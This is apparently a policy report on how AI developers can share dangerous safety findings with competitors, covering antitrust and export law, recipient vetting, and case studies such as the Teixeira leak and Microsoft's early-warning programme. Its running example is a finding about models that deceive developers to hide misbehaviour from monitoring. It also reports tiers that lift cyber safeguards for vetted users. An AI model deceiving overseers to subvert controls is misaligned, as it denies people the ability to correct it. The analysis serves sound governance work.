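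Much of the dispute is about slowing down, and there is far more agreement about sharing. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, opposes an exemption partly because he thinks antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI is therefore probably right that A may warn B about a dangerous training step without a waiver.

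A's lawyers may still not let it do so. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have not replaced them. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The writers have an interest in the argument because they helped to shape a bill on the subject, but they can also point to testimony to Congress by Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify adversarial distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

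Official reassurance would not remove the risk of private lawsuits either. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver. A therefore has good reason to keep discussion of release dates out of its warning to B, even though the suit is not about sharing findings.

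### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share in good faith information about certain AI security risks. Google supported the bill, and one of its executives praised its "clear rules of the road" in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

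The bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; theft or distillation by a hostile state; and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or control it, for instance through deception. A's finding about models that hide misbehaviour would fit this last kind fairly well.

The bill's conditions resemble the rules for a clean team. Companies must share information for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve any other purpose. A recipient has protection only if it uses the information for security and has "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. B would risk its exemption by letting the strategist read the file. The bill never protects exchanges of price or cost information.

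A company that claims the exemption has to prove that it qualifies, so it would want records of who received a finding and why. The recipient has to have the internal controls, but A could prove its good faith more easily if it had checked B's controls first. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the sharing by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, as sending instructions for making deceptive models to hundreds of people might.

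The bill is unlikely to pass, at least in the short term. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Claims Journal also cited a source who said the Schiff–Banks bill was now part of the defence bill, but called the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year slim.

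### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed a law of this kind in 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Justice Department and the FTC had announced the year before that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats, but companies still hesitated. The Act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects them from some lawsuits and requires recipients to obey any lawful limits the sender sets on use and onward sharing.

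The Act is still in force in early December 2026. It was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has since extended it through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House's version of the defence bill would extend it to 2035. In early November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

Whether the Act covers a finding depends on what was found, though Just Security is mostly right that it does not cover the current risks from AI. The Act is about threats to the security of information systems, so it probably covers details of how outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. There is also a good case that it covers a jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files, but a much weaker case that it covers one that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen. A's finding involves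 no attacker or break-in, so A probably could not rely on the Act. Whether the Act covers distillation is uncertain, partly because it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use.

### Export controls and nationality

Under US export rules, information can count as exported without leaving the country. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a *deemed export* to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. If B's engineer works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, A may need a government licence to show her a controlled document that it could show her American colleagues without one.

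Many safety findings probably contain no controlled technology. The rules also generally exclude information that is freely available to the public, so A might be able to publish a finding without a licence but need one to tell a single engineer. Under a change the US government announced in 2021, the controls on technology for hacking software do not apply to reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it. This exemption depends on the recipient's job, so it is quite close to a need-to-know test.

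Export controls can change quickly. The US government imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026, according to Just Security. Sharing a finding that included technical details of those models might have required a licence during those days but not afterwards. Meserole also asked Congress for clear guidance on export controls.

Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone needs a finding or will keep it safe, and US employment law limits how far companies can treat staff differently because of citizenship or national origin. A sender would do better to ask about nationality only when its lawyers have established that the material is controlled, and then to ask only whether the person may lawfully receive it.

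### Trade secrets

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. A's training settings would probably qualify. A could lose that protection by emailing them to its rivals without conditions, so it needs a confidentiality agreement first. A record of who received the settings and why each person needed them would also help A show that its measures were reasonable.

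B has its own reason to keep the group small. Suppose forty of its researchers read A's settings and B later releases a model trained in a similar way. A may suspect B of misusing A's secrets, and B will struggle to show that its researchers developed the method independently. B's lawyers may therefore prefer to receive only the warning and the test. A's finding might also include another company's secrets, such as a data supplier's, and A would need that company's permission to share them.

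### Duties to report to the authorities

Some laws require developers to report incidents to the authorities:

- The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
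- New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

These laws require companies to report incidents, and sharing a finding is not in itself an incident, so A does not have to notify a regulator merely because it has warned B. But the warning may lead B to discover something that it does have to report. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. A found its fault with such a test, so it may have nothing to report. If A's warning prompts B's engineer to search B's records and she finds the same behaviour in ordinary use, B may have 15 days to report it.

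A cautious lawyer at B might therefore prefer not to hear from A. That would be a poor strategy in the EU, where providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks even if no competitor warns them.

A's agreement with B must also let B disclose whatever the law requires, even if it otherwise bans onward sharing. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and the EU's AI Act binds officials to confidentiality, but A still has to accept that officials it has never checked may read part of its finding.

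## How have other fields checked recipients, and what went wrong?

Governments, virologists and software companies have all tried to restrict dangerous information to people who need it. In the best-documented failures, the recipients' identities were known. An airman with a top-secret clearance read intelligence unrelated to his job, and a security company broke a confidentiality agreement it had signed. In another case, chip makers kept a secret for seven months but didn't tell some of the people who needed to know.

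### The US rule for classified information

The US government's rule is probably the most detailed. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets three conditions for access to classified information:

1. The head of an agency, or someone the head has chosen for the task, decides that the person is eligible, normally after a background investigation.
2. The person signs an approved non-disclosure agreement.
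3. The person has a need to know the information.

The first two steps, the clearance and the signed agreement, can remain valid for years. An earlier order, from 1995, leaves the third step, deciding whether the person needs the information, to an authorised holder, meaning someone who already has proper access. If an analyst asks a colleague for a report, the colleague should confirm that she has the right clearance and has signed the agreement, and then decide whether her assignment requires it.

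One weakness of this arrangement is that everyone who receives a document can decide who else needs it. The 2009 order generally lets one agency pass another's information to a third without asking, provided the new recipient meets the three conditions. The agency that produced the information can prevent this by marking it as requiring permission to share. Developer A would probably want an equivalent marking on its instructions for making a deceptive model. Otherwise B's engineer would decide which of her colleagues should have them, and she knows less than A about how dangerous they are.

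Some of the order's less famous provisions would also be useful to AI developers:

- Agencies must establish that a person needs access before they start the clearance process, which limits how many people they clear.
- They must update their standing distribution lists at least once a year, and recipients must tell them about relevant changes in status.
- When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head can authorise disclosure to people who are not eligible, but must keep both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum.
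- Officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment, and they can face punishment for classifying improperly as well as for disclosing improperly.

People designing a scheme can easily overlook the emergency provision. If the rules made no allowance for urgency and A learned on a Friday that B would release a faulty model on Monday, A's staff would have to choose between breaking the rules and saying nothing.

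AI developers cannot copy everything in the order. The government can prosecute people who disclose its secrets, while A would mostly have to rely on suing B or refusing to share with it again. The rule also works only if someone makes the third decision.

### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He received a top-secret clearance in 2021, and his job gave him an account on the Pentagon's top-secret network. From about February 2022 he posted classified information to a chat group on Discord, first as text and later as photographs of documents, some of which described troop locations in a war then under way. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

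Teixeira met the order's first two conditions but not the third. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) explains that specialists who maintain a classified system need access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. Teixeira's account gave him both. Some people in the unit also wrongly believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find.

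The 1995 order assumes that a reader asks a holder, who then decides whether to share. On a searchable network, the reader can open the file without anyone making that decision. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that the traditional approach was no longer sufficient, and pointed to a newer principle in some top-secret rules, under which people may acquire only the information essential to their duties. That fixes a gap in the wording, but it probably would not have stopped Teixeira, who carried on after direct orders to stop. Separate permissions for maintaining the system and reading its contents might have done more, as might controls on printing, since anyone on the night shift could print large numbers of documents without being noticed.

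Teixeira's colleagues did notice that he was reading intelligence:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing it on top-secret websites and told his supervisor, but nobody made a written record.
- On 15 September, a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it and to stop research for which he had no need to know, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he had shredded it.
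- On 25 October, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer some himself, apparently using top-secret information. His superiors again ordered him to stop.
- On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence once more.

After the fourth incident, the unit gave security officials what the Inspector General calls a "substantially minimized version" of its concerns, without the written records. Three people knew they had a duty to report the details but deliberately did not. Some in the unit feared security officials would overreact. The Inspector General thought a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel.

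Teixeira's colleagues had therefore correctly judged that he had no need for the material. His access was not revoked because the people who had the evidence did not give it to the people who could close his account. The same could easily happen between companies. If B's safety engineer moves to the product team, her manager will know immediately, but A will not know unless someone at B is responsible for telling A.

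Teixeira's background investigation turned up some negative information, which officials did not consider serious enough to deny him a clearance. They told his unit that he had been cleared but not what the investigation had found. There are decent privacy reasons for withholding those details, but the Inspector General thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known them.

The unit had also encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General found that the briefings revealed more than this purpose required and made it harder to question anyone's need to know. Feynman's experience at Los Alamos suggests that the aim was sensible, but people who keep a network running can learn that commanders depend on it without learning where the troops are. Similarly, the staff who run A's new test at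 B can learn what it detects without learning how to produce the fault.

### The H5N1 papers

The Air Force had a need-to-know rule that people failed to follow, while influenza researchers in 2011 needed one at short notice and had none.

Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

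The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would look for a way to give the full version to people with a legitimate need. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 infected poultry clearly had such a need, because they could check their samples for the dangerous mutations. So did vaccine researchers, who could test whether existing vaccines would work.

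A wants to do something similar with its own finding, sharing the warning widely but restricting the method. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a clear plan to give responsible scientists the missing details. Nobody found a workable plan over the next three months.

It was hard to agree on who should choose the recipients. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain of the virus, so Indonesian laboratories had a strong claim to the results. Indonesia had also spent years in dispute with richer countries over the terms for sharing its flu samples, and a list of approved recipients drawn up in Washington might have further damaged cooperation. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts and officials together in Geneva. They doubted that anyone could set up a system for restricted sharing quickly,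 and preferred to delay both papers, then publish them in full.

Withholding the methods also created legal problems. It could have brought them under US export controls, which mostly don't apply to published research, and made it harder to send them to foreign laboratories. Freedom-of-information law might also have obliged the government to release any copy it held.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

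No institution accepted by both governments and scientists was able to certify which laboratories had a legitimate need for the details, so the choice was mostly between publishing everything and publishing very little. It is unclear how much this affected the vote, because the board had also changed its mind about the danger. The revised papers explained the experiments better, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. A system for restricting access might have failed anyway, since a great many laboratories had a reasonable claim to the details.

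Checking recipients is easier in AI in some respects, because far fewer organisations train advanced AI models than study influenza. But three months was too short for governments and scientists to agree on a system from scratch, so AI developers would do better to agree on how they will judge need before one of them has an urgent finding.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases fixes for flaws in its software once a month. Attackers can compare the fixed software with the old version, work out what the flaw was, and attack customers who have not yet installed the update. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies details of the flaws shortly before each release, so that their products can block such attacks from the first day.

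According to Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the team behind the programme, Microsoft at the time vetted each applicant on whether it could protect customers and how many it served, and required a non-disclosure agreement. Partners then received a technical description of each flaw, step-by-step instructions for detecting attacks, and a harmless file that triggered the flaw, for testing their products.

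These criteria mainly test need, and do so fairly well. A company that makes antivirus software for Windows plainly needs to know what to block. Microsoft also checks afterwards whether partners have used the information. Under Microsoft's current published rules, each partner gives feedback on the data ten days after a release, and after 30 days reports which flaws it built protections for. Partners that do too little can lose their place. A could similarly ask B whether its engineer ran the new test, on which models, and what B changed as a result.

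However, a company that needs information can still leak it. In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows, and two days later code that used the flaw to crash computers was public. *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match what Microsoft had given its partners. According to SecurityWeek, it contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. That May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

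Microsoft had checked that its partners could use the information, but had relied on a contract to make them protect it. The contract gave Microsoft grounds to expel DPTech but could not undo the leak. The markers helped show where the code had come from. A could likewise make small, harmless changes to each recipient's copy of a document, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. This would not work if the recipient rewrote the document before leaking it.

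### The 2025 SharePoint attacks

Another case was more damaging, but the evidence is less certain. In May 2025 a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* describes what followed, relying partly on Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the part of the security company Trend Micro that ran the contest. Childs gave the dates on which Microsoft notified its partners. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the date of the first attacks, and Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) gives the dates of the fixes.

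| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Microsoft sends partners its first notice |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice, and the earliest attempted attacks that Microsoft later found |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a fix, which proves incomplete |
| 18 July | One group begins to deploy ransomware |
| 21 July | Microsoft completes the fixes |

The attackers took over more than 400 servers. Microsoft attributed the attacks to two groups working for the Chinese state and a third group based in China. China's government denied involvement.

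Childs thought someone in the programme had most likely used the notices to build the attack, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The timing supports this explanation. The first attacks came before the first fix, so those attackers could not have learned about the flaw by studying the fix. The attacks also began 13 days after the first notice, which would have been long enough to write one.

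There are other explanations. The contest had made it public that SharePoint had a serious flaw, an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, and a capable group might have found the flaw independently. Viettel and Trend Micro also had the details well before any partner did. There is no evidence that either leaked them, but Childs was assessing a leak that could have come from his own employer. Microsoft's staff could also have been a source, and ProPublica reported that the company employed engineers in China to support some of its products.

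Nobody has publicly established that a leak from the programme caused the attacks. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating the possibility. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* concluded that Microsoft had "evidently" found leaks, but this seems to be an inference from the company's later rule changes. Only the 2012 leak has led to a public finding against a named partner.

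If a sender shares a finding with 20 organisations and an attacker later uses the method it describes, the sender may never learn whether a recipient leaked it or the attacker worked it out alone. In that case, the sender can't tell which recipients to trust next time.

### Recipients who must report to their governments

Microsoft changed the programme before there was a public answer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported in August that since July the company had limited access for participants in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These participants now received a general written description of a flaw instead of a working demonstration.

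Since 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the government within two days. It is less clear whether this duty covers flaws that a security company learns about in somebody else's product.

Where such a duty applies, a non-disclosure agreement is weak protection. Even an honest company may have to break either its contract with Microsoft or the law at home, and it will probably obey the law. Vetting its staff more carefully would not help.

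Microsoft now asks applicants to declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties, and uses the answer to decide how early they can receive information.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Open to companies with a reporting duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes, but with general information only |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No |
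| Validate | By invitation; timing not published | No |

The longest notice on this public scale is five days. Before the attacks, partners typically received their first notice two weeks ahead, according to Childs in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Microsoft has therefore restricted who receives the information and shortened the time most trusted partners hold it. Entry to the higher tiers depends partly on a company's record of using earlier notices well, so a new partner gets less sensitive information until it has built that record.

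The new rule is fairer than one based on nationality, because it concerns what a recipient may have to do with the information. But some of the restricted companies are long-established defenders with many customers, who will now get protection later. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Mei Danowski, who studies China's security industry, called it reasonable for Microsoft to work with two of the oldest, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, if they were not under sanctions. Experts cited in the same article said Chinese security companies differ in how willing they are to take part in offensive hacking, but a rule about reporting duties does not account for this difference.

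AI developers could not use Microsoft's question about reporting duties unchanged, because California and the EU also require them to report certain incidents. A sender that excluded every company with a reporting duty would have few recipients left. It would need to ask each recipient which findings the recipient must report, in how much detail, and whether the agency that receives the report might use it to attack others.

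### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams also share a lot of information without Microsoft's elaborate admission process. Many of them use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a message. A British government agency developed it in the early 2000s, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, now maintains it. The current version, from 2022, has these labels.

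| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the sender. The labels are quick to apply and easy to understand, and A could use different ones for different parts of its finding. It might mark the warning about the training step GREEN, the new test AMBER+STRICT, and the recipe RED. The choice between AMBER+STRICT and plain AMBER would matter a good deal for the outside evaluator, because under plain AMBER she could pass the test to her clients, some of whom compete with A.

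The protocol contains no check on recipients. Under both AMBER labels, the recipient's organisation decides which of its own people need to know, and the sender normally never learns who they are. The labels are legally binding only if a contract makes them so. If a team ignores them, others may stop sharing with it. That risk is a real deterrent in a small community whose members deal with one another every week, but a weak one against somebody who needs to leak only once.

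### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Restricting information too much also causes harm, as the embargo on two hardware flaws showed. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out early. In 2017 researchers discovered that this guesswork leaves traces that a malicious program can use to work out passwords and other secrets. They called the two main forms of the attack Spectre and Meltdown. Almost every computer and phone was vulnerable to at least one of them.

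Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers soon found them independently. The companies eventually agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. They brought in others to prepare fixes, including Microsoft, Apple, some Linux developers and the largest cloud computing companies.

Many organisations that had to deal with the flaws were not on the list. Smaller cloud companies, which also ran different customers' programs on the same machines, learned about the flaws when the public did. So did the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers of the related FreeBSD heard only in late December. Intel did not tell the US government before the news became public, although its early recipients reportedly included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel later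 told members of Congress that it had informed only companies that could help it protect users.

That is a narrow need-to-know test. Intel asked who could help fix the problem, but gave too little weight to who would have to protect themselves or advise others. Those left out included the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, whose job includes advising the public on such flaws. In its first public notice, the center said that fully removing the vulnerability required replacing the processor. It soon changed this advice to installing software updates, which most people could do.

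The embargo ended six days early, apparently without a deliberate leak. Linux developers work in public, and observers noticed that they were rushing through a large and unusual change. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why his company's chips did not need it, which gave outsiders a strong hint about the flaw. Journalists worked out part of the story by 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day. B could similarly give away A's finding if its engineers suddenly removed a common training step from code that outsiders can see.

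Intel had some reason to keep the list of recipients short, because a longer one might have ended the embargo sooner. But not every organisation it left out needed seven months' notice or a working attack. A few days' notice and a description of the available fixes would have helped the smaller cloud companies prepare and the CERT Coordination Center give better advice.

A would repeat Intel's mistake if it warned only developers with enough researchers to help it understand the fault and left out small developers that use the same training step.

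## What can be certified about a recipient, and by whom?

Developer A cannot investigate everyone who asks for its finding, so it has to rely on people who already know the requesters. Seven kinds of fact about a recipient are worth certifying, and somebody is well placed to vouch for each one, but none of these people can vouch for need-to-know itself.

| Fact | Who can attest to it | Evidence | How soon it goes out of date | How someone could fake it |
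|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A government, or a company that checks government documents | Passport; company registration | Years | Forged papers, or a real person's borrowed login |
| Employment and role | The employer | Personnel records; company email account | Any day | An inflated job title, or an account left open after someone leaves |
| Personal vetting | Whoever investigated the person | Criminal records, references, interviews | Gradually and without warning | Lies or omissions by the candidate or a referee |
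| The organisation's security | An independent auditor | Audit report | Months | An audit that leaves out the system that will hold the finding |
| Contractual duties | The parties to the contract | The signed contract | On the contract's end date | A signature from someone without authority |
| Conflicts of interest | The recipient, with someone else checking | Declared clients, shares and second jobs | With each new client or investment | Leaving something out |
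| Assignment to a named task | The recipient's manager | Project records; written authorisation | Days or weeks | An invented task, or a real one described too broadly |

### Checking the person

Two programmes already check many of these facts. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let approved security professionals use AI models for work that the companies' safeguards normally block, such as writing code that exploits a flaw.

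Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to show a physical passport or similar photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish who applied, but somebody else may be using the account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the outsiders who reached Anthropic's Mythos model used the login of a forum member who worked for a contractor. OpenAI now makes individual members register a physical security key, whose secret nobody can copy to another device. That should stop a remote thief, but it won't stop a member from lending the key to a friend.

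The employer knows a person's role best, but it also chooses her job title, so B could simply rename its product strategist a safety lead. A team is harder to fake than a title. Anthropic asks companies with in-house red teams (groups that attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) for the team's name, leader and approximate size, and the company may later add only people on that team. Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

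A learns very little from a statement that someone has passed vetting, because vetting can mean anything from a quick records search to months of interviews. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for staff at the most advanced AI developers. The lowest requires baseline checks, and the top two add interviews with the candidate and with referees. A certificate should therefore record which checks were done and when. The date matters because people change. Jack Teixeira, for example, began leaking the year after he received his clearance.

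More intrusive methods are not always better. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably.

### Checking the organisation and its promises

An auditor can assess an organisation's security without knowing anything about A's finding. The evidence Anthropic accepts from in-house red teams includes an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

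A should check what the auditor examined. An audit of the systems that serve B's customers provides little information about the research network where the engineer would keep the file.

Contracts are easier to check, because A is normally a party and has its own copy. But a contract shows only that the recipient made a promise, and the Chinese company that Microsoft expelled in 2012 had signed a contract. A also can't see the recipient's contracts with others. The outside evaluator, for instance, may have promised another client to report any fault she learns of that could affect its models.

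Conflicts of interest are the hardest of the seven to certify, since only the recipient knows all of her interests. An issuer can state that she declared her interests and that someone checked the declaration, but not that she has no conflicts. In *AI Security Priorities*, for example, three contributors who work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, disclosed that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. The research institute RAND gave this disclosure to the paper's reviewers, who also had to declare their own interests.

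B's engineer works for A's competitor, a conflict of interest she cannot avoid. A can still ask about other conflicts that would affect how she used the finding, such as a second role in product planning.

The recipient's manager is the best person to say what she is currently working on. Anthropic similarly requires in-house red teams to confirm that a person with authority over a system approves each test in advance. A manager can lie about a task, but somebody can later compare a claim about particular work on a particular date with the company's records.

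### Why nobody can certify need in general

Need depends on the person, the finding and the task, whereas identity depends only on the person, and employment on the person and the company. A change in the person, finding or task can therefore change whether the need exists. B's engineer needs A's new test to check B's models for hidden misbehaviour. She does not need A's data and settings for that task, at least until the test finds the fault and she has to look for its cause. If she moves to a project on making models cheaper to run, she will no longer need the test either, although her name, employer and vetting will be the same.

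Need also depends on what else is available. If another developer publishes an equally good test next week, the engineer will no longer need A's version, even though nothing at B has changed.

No issuer can certify once, for all findings, that a recipient has a need to know, because it would have to foresee every finding that the sharing organisation might make. An issuer could certify the recipient's need for one finding if the organisation showed it that finding, but the organisation would have to check the issuer first.

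Something close to need can be certified for a narrow class of findings. Whoever maintains B's defences against jailbreaks will probably need most new jailbreaks that work on B's models, much as makers of antivirus software need most of Microsoft's early warnings. Certifying this saves a lot of time, but it also means sending people some findings they don't need. It works best for findings that are frequent, similar to one another and not very dangerous, so it is poorly suited to instructions for making a deceptive model, which meet none of these conditions.

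For findings like that, the best available substitute is a signed, dated statement of what the engineer is doing, why, and until when, from a manager who is accountable for it. A, which knows what the finding contains, then judges whether it would help her do that work.

### Can A believe B's manager?

B wants the finding, so its manager has a reason to sign, but if the finding leaks, much of the harm will fall on A or the public.

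How much this matters depends on how often managers sign for people who don't need what they ask for. Suppose half the people at B who ask for a finding really need it, and managers always sign for those who do. If managers also sign for everyone else, an applicant with a signature still has a 50% chance of needing the finding. If they sign for only one in ten of the others, that chance rises to about 91%. Nobody knows the real rates, but A can make careless signatures less common in several ways.

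A can insist that the manager's statement be detailed. "Works on AI safety" is true of hundreds of people and commits the manager to almost nothing. If he writes that the recipient is testing two particular models and will finish by 18 December, B's records will later show whether that was true. A false written statement would also help A's case if A sued.

A can also ask for a second signature from someone at B who has a reason to refuse. B's lawyers are good candidates because they have their own reasons to keep the number of readers small. Scher suggests a broader version for verifying that companies obey an international ban on some AI research. Five or more employees from different divisions would sign each statement. More signers means more people who might object or report a lie, but they all work for the same employer, and someone in another division may know nothing about the engineer's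 task.

Limiting the number of readers may work better than either, because it gives the employer its own reason to refuse. Anthropic allows an organisation at most 75 users in one tier of its programme and 25 in another. If A let B name only three readers, a manager who signed for the strategist would use up a place an engineer could have had.

These measures do little about a manager who honestly overestimates what his team needs, so A should make the final judgement. They also don't ensure that B will tell A when the task ends. Teixeira's unit had good reason to report him but still played the problem down. It is therefore safer for the statement to expire after a week or two, so that the engineer's access ends unless B acts to extend it.

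### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet users of dangerous capabilities

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changed at the time. When a user asked for code to exploit a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 model refused and offered defensive help. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the code but would not run it against a live website. The more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a test service.

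Anthropic initially chose the members of Glasswing itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received early access to Mythos in April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in that software. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Both companies now sort approved users into tiers.

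| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced, authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | None published |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
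| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, and writing the tools for them | 75 |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

A user's tier greatly affects what they can do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 5.5 model ten simulated hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. For users without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access. Putting an applicant in the wrong tier could therefore be a serious mistake.

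OpenAI considers applicants' identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check by an outside company, Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review. An approval specifies the users and which models and part of the organisation's account they may use.

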